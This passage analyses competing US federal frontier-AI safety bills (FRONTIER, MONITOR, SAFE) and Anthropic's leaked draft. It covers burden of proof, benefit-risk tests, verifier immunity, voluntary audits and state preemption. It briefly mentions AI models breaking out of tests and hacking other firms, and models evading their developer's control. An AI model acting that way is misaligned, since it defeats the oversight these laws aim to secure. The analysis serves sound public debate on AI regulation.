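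The Hand test in negligence law compares the cost of one more safeguard with the harm it would prevent, while the FRONTIER test compares the whole model's benefits with its whole catastrophic risk. The imaginary developer's model carries an expected loss of $1 million a year. If its users gain more than that, the model passes without any safeguards, even though a $300,000 filter would prevent $500,000 of harm. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring companies to adopt widely accepted practices, so a verifier could still object if a company lacked a filter that all its rivals use.

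The test becomes more permissive as the promised benefits grow. If a company expects a model to bring $100 billion a year in medical and economic gains, those gains would outweigh a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, which has an expected cost of $50 billion. The American benchmark for damage to a reactor core is a hundred times stricter than that 1%. The result would probably depend heavily on the company's own forecast of the benefits, and those benefits may go to people other than those at risk.

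On other points the definitions are stricter than they first appear. The bill excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, unless the source is another general-purpose AI model. A company therefore could not excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. This removes one way that accepted risk can rise over time under marginal-risk rules.

However, the harm must arise from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws contain this condition but the June draft lacked it. Under this condition, sixty separate attacks that each killed one person would not count as a catastrophe, even if one model had clearly contributed to all of them.

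### Three bills and a company's draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table also includes the draft Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn. The FRONTIER row follows the July text, and a dash marks a point the comparison does not cover.

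| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What happens before a release is blocked | Who pays for violations or harm | Are cost or lost benefits weighed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | companies, within minimum requirements from Commerce | licensed private verifiers | the Commerce Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk and justify the order if challenged | developers pay fines, and verifiers are immune from most lawsuits | yes, the model's benefits against its catastrophic risk |
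| MONITOR | the government, through licences | independent verification organisations | nothing, because a model needs approval before release | – | – |
| SAFE | the government | government evaluators inside the companies | the Commerce Secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous | developers, for unintended actions of their models against third parties | – |
| Anthropic's draft | no government standard | private evaluators who certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is imminent | – | yes, the harm of blocking |

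Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, mainly because it addresses the speed of development. Under SAFE, the federal AI institute, CAISI, could require a company to keep the growth of its models' abilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. MONITOR requires approval for each release, but a company could still train a far more capable model and use it internally.

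The sponsors give similar reasons. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs objecting that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. Maloy, the only Republican backer, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued in September that independent monitors inside AI companies were promising, but that only legislation could make every company accept them. A coalition also demanded binding standards in a letter that month.

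Hashim thinks SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would apply almost at once. FRONTIER's July text is hardly faster, since it would give Commerce 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest developers a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If the bill became law in March 2027 and Commerce issued a licence on the day its rules were due, a company could wait until late August 2028 to hire one, about the time SAFE's main duties would start. In the 18 months before December 2026, several laboratories released more than one generation of models.

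None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof may matter more than the definition of acceptable risk, because the evidence is so weak that often nobody will be able to show whether a model's risk is above or below the limit. The company may sell such a model if the government must prove it too dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe enough.

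FRONTIER puts the burden of justifying restrictions on the government. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Ignoring an order can cost up to $10 million a day. "Imminent" means "present or impending", with no probability attached, so a Secretary and a company could interpret it very differently.

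In that version, the verifiers would supply much of the evidence. They would have to report at least every six months, and within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. They could lose their licences if models they approved turn out to lack acceptable protection. Victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

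The verifiers' immunity from liability is easier to defend than it looks, because a small auditing firm could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Liability would add little to its caution and might keep it out of the business. But the immunity also leaves the risk of losing its licence as the main restraint on a verifier that wants to please its clients, and how well that works depends on how readily Commerce would revoke a licence.

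MONITOR would instead put the burden on developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. SAFE falls between the two, since models would have to meet government standards but the Secretary would have to step in to block one.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that a check before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. Suppose five laboratories each release six models a year, and a team of evaluators needs six weeks for each model. That is 180 weeks of work a year, which four teams can manage. Two teams would fall 76 weeks further behind every year, and the government would then have to delay releases or allow some without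 full testing. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal AI centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

OpenAI's proposal relies on a private assessment industry that hardly exists yet. The institute points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent. OpenAI would also keep companies liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, but it states this as a principle and offers no workable standard.

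### Why Anthropic's draft angered its allies

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

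*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects safety advocates' objections to the draft bill. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Commerce could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could not do so either, because the draft would override their laws on frontier AI.

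The sharpest dispute is over what a judge may consider. Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode points out that the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

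Suppose Commerce shows that a model has a 1% chance, over the next three months, of causing an attack that does $100 billion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, and that blocking the model for those months would cost the company and its users $600 million. A judge who weighed both amounts would block it, but a judge who followed the draft's list would count only the $600 million.

The court would reach this question only after Commerce had shown a risk above the threshold, so the danger would already have been considered, but only as a yes or no. A threat to 60 people and a threat to six million both pass the threshold, and the draft contains no instruction to treat them differently. Ordinary American law on emergency injunctions is more balanced, because judges weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get an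 order against a frontier model than it is now.

Anthropic initially defended the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said it had advocated them since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other problems. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports the promised revision. Neither response, as reported, explains why a court should consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it.

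The motive for giving courts a strong role is reasonable. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and a company in that position has reason to fear an official who can switch off its product. Independent judges are a sensible protection against abuse of that power, but they can provide it while weighing both kinds of harm. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

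### Voluntary auditors and consumer law

While Congress debates, the executive branch has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

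The Accord will therefore put auditors into these companies well before any of the bills could. But the companies are hiring them before the minimum standards exist, and a voluntary commitment gives an auditor no legal power to stop a release. The early audits will probably establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but not whether those procedures reduce the risk enough.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using existing consumer protection law. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that Anthropic had warned of significant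 costs and possible changes to how it designs its models.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices. A company deceives its customers if, for example, it advertises a safeguard that it does not use. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. This test already weighs danger against benefit, and the commission can apply it to AI without a new statute. But the test concerns injury to consumers, so it fits a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice much better than an epidemic whose victims never used the product.

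### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Investors and founders have made the main economic case against these bills since SB 1047. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than a hundred founders argued in 2024 that responsibility should fall on those who misuse a model rather than those who build it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", small companies that cannot afford the lawyers and auditors that large ones already employ. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li added that SB 1047 would hurt universities, which depend on models that others publish. In each version of this argument, rules meant to restrain the largest developers shield them from competition and keep useful products from the public.

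Few people have estimated the cost of compliance. In 2025, before the RAISE Act was amended, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute had several AI models read it and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their answers ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is between $220,000 and $560,000, or at most 0.6% of the $100 million that a developer had to spend on computing before the act applied. Estimates from chatbots are weak evidence, and these cover only paperwork. Like the European estimates, they leave out the safeguards themselves and any delay, which cost far more.

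A fixed cost weighs more heavily on a smaller company. If audits and reports under FRONTIER cost $5 million a year, a developer that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, the minimum at which the bill requires an annual audit, would pay 1.5% of its annual AI budget. One that spends $10 billion a year would pay 0.05%. But even 1.5% is unlikely to decide which company survives. Most start-ups that build products on someone else's model would pay nothing directly.

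Flat fines are a better example of the problem. FRONTIER's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million a day, whether a company has $50 million in revenue or $50 billion. The European Union bases fines on a percentage of sales, which treats small companies more evenly.

Incumbents could gain their largest advantage from delay. If a licence takes three months, a large company can keep selling last year's model while it waits, but a start-up whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. This objection applies strongly to MONITOR, which requires approval before release, and only weakly to FRONTIER, which doesn't. Faster review for new entrants would help, although a new company's model is not necessarily safer.

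The theory also implies that the largest companies should welcome expensive rules, but their record is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic's draft would create audits so cheap that they could hardly keep a rival out. Large developers seem to prefer a single light federal law to rules that only they can afford. Some investors who make the argument also have a stake in the outcome, because they own shares in companies that would have to comply.

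Developers of open models have a separate complaint that exemptions for small companies do not address. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. Meta objected to SB 1047 partly because a developer might be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies. SAFE's liability for a model's unintended actions could raise the same problem, unless that liability ends when someone else modifies the model.

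FRONTIER's July text is also ambiguous because it counts the computing used for both original training and later fine-tuning, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer and have to publish reports. Legislators could fix that with a sentence, but the underlying conflict is harder to remove because an open model's release is irreversible, which also makes its residual risk hard to reduce later.

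### Facts, values and who decides

Better evidence could end some of these disputes. Once the Accord's auditors have started work, companies will know what an outside audit costs, and they could settle much of the argument about compliance costs by publishing what they pay. FRONTIER's July text would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on how independent private verifiers are, which could help show whether they go easy on their clients. Testing will also settle the disagreement over whether a computing threshold misses dangerous small models.

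Other disputes would remain even with perfect information. Two people may agree that a model will probably speed up the search for new medicines, and that it has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of enabling a disaster, but disagree about releasing it because they differ on what people owe to those they put at risk. FRONTIER's benefit test lets gains to users offset danger to strangers, whereas SAFE's liability rule would make a developer compensate third parties for harm from its model's unintended actions, however useful the model had been to everyone else.

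Much of the rest concerns who should decide. Policy Gradients, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises FRONTIER for relying on licensed verifiers, who can update their methods, instead of writing technical standards into law. Schiff's bill would give the final decision to a licensing authority, SAFE would give it to the Commerce Secretary, and Anthropic's draft would give it to a judge. These preferences partly reflect whom each side distrusts. Safety advocates doubt that a company will pick a strict evaluator, and Anthropic has reason to doubt that officials will treat it fairly.

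Congress and the states are divided over the same question. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the case for one national standard, which would spare companies from following different rules in different states. The added cost of complying with separate state laws is probably modest while those laws resemble one another, but it would grow if they diverged.

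In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it would override so many state laws. Its successor, the July version of FRONTIER, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. By December the sponsors had changed course, and none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. New York could therefore restore its ban on unreasonable risk even if Congress passed one of them.
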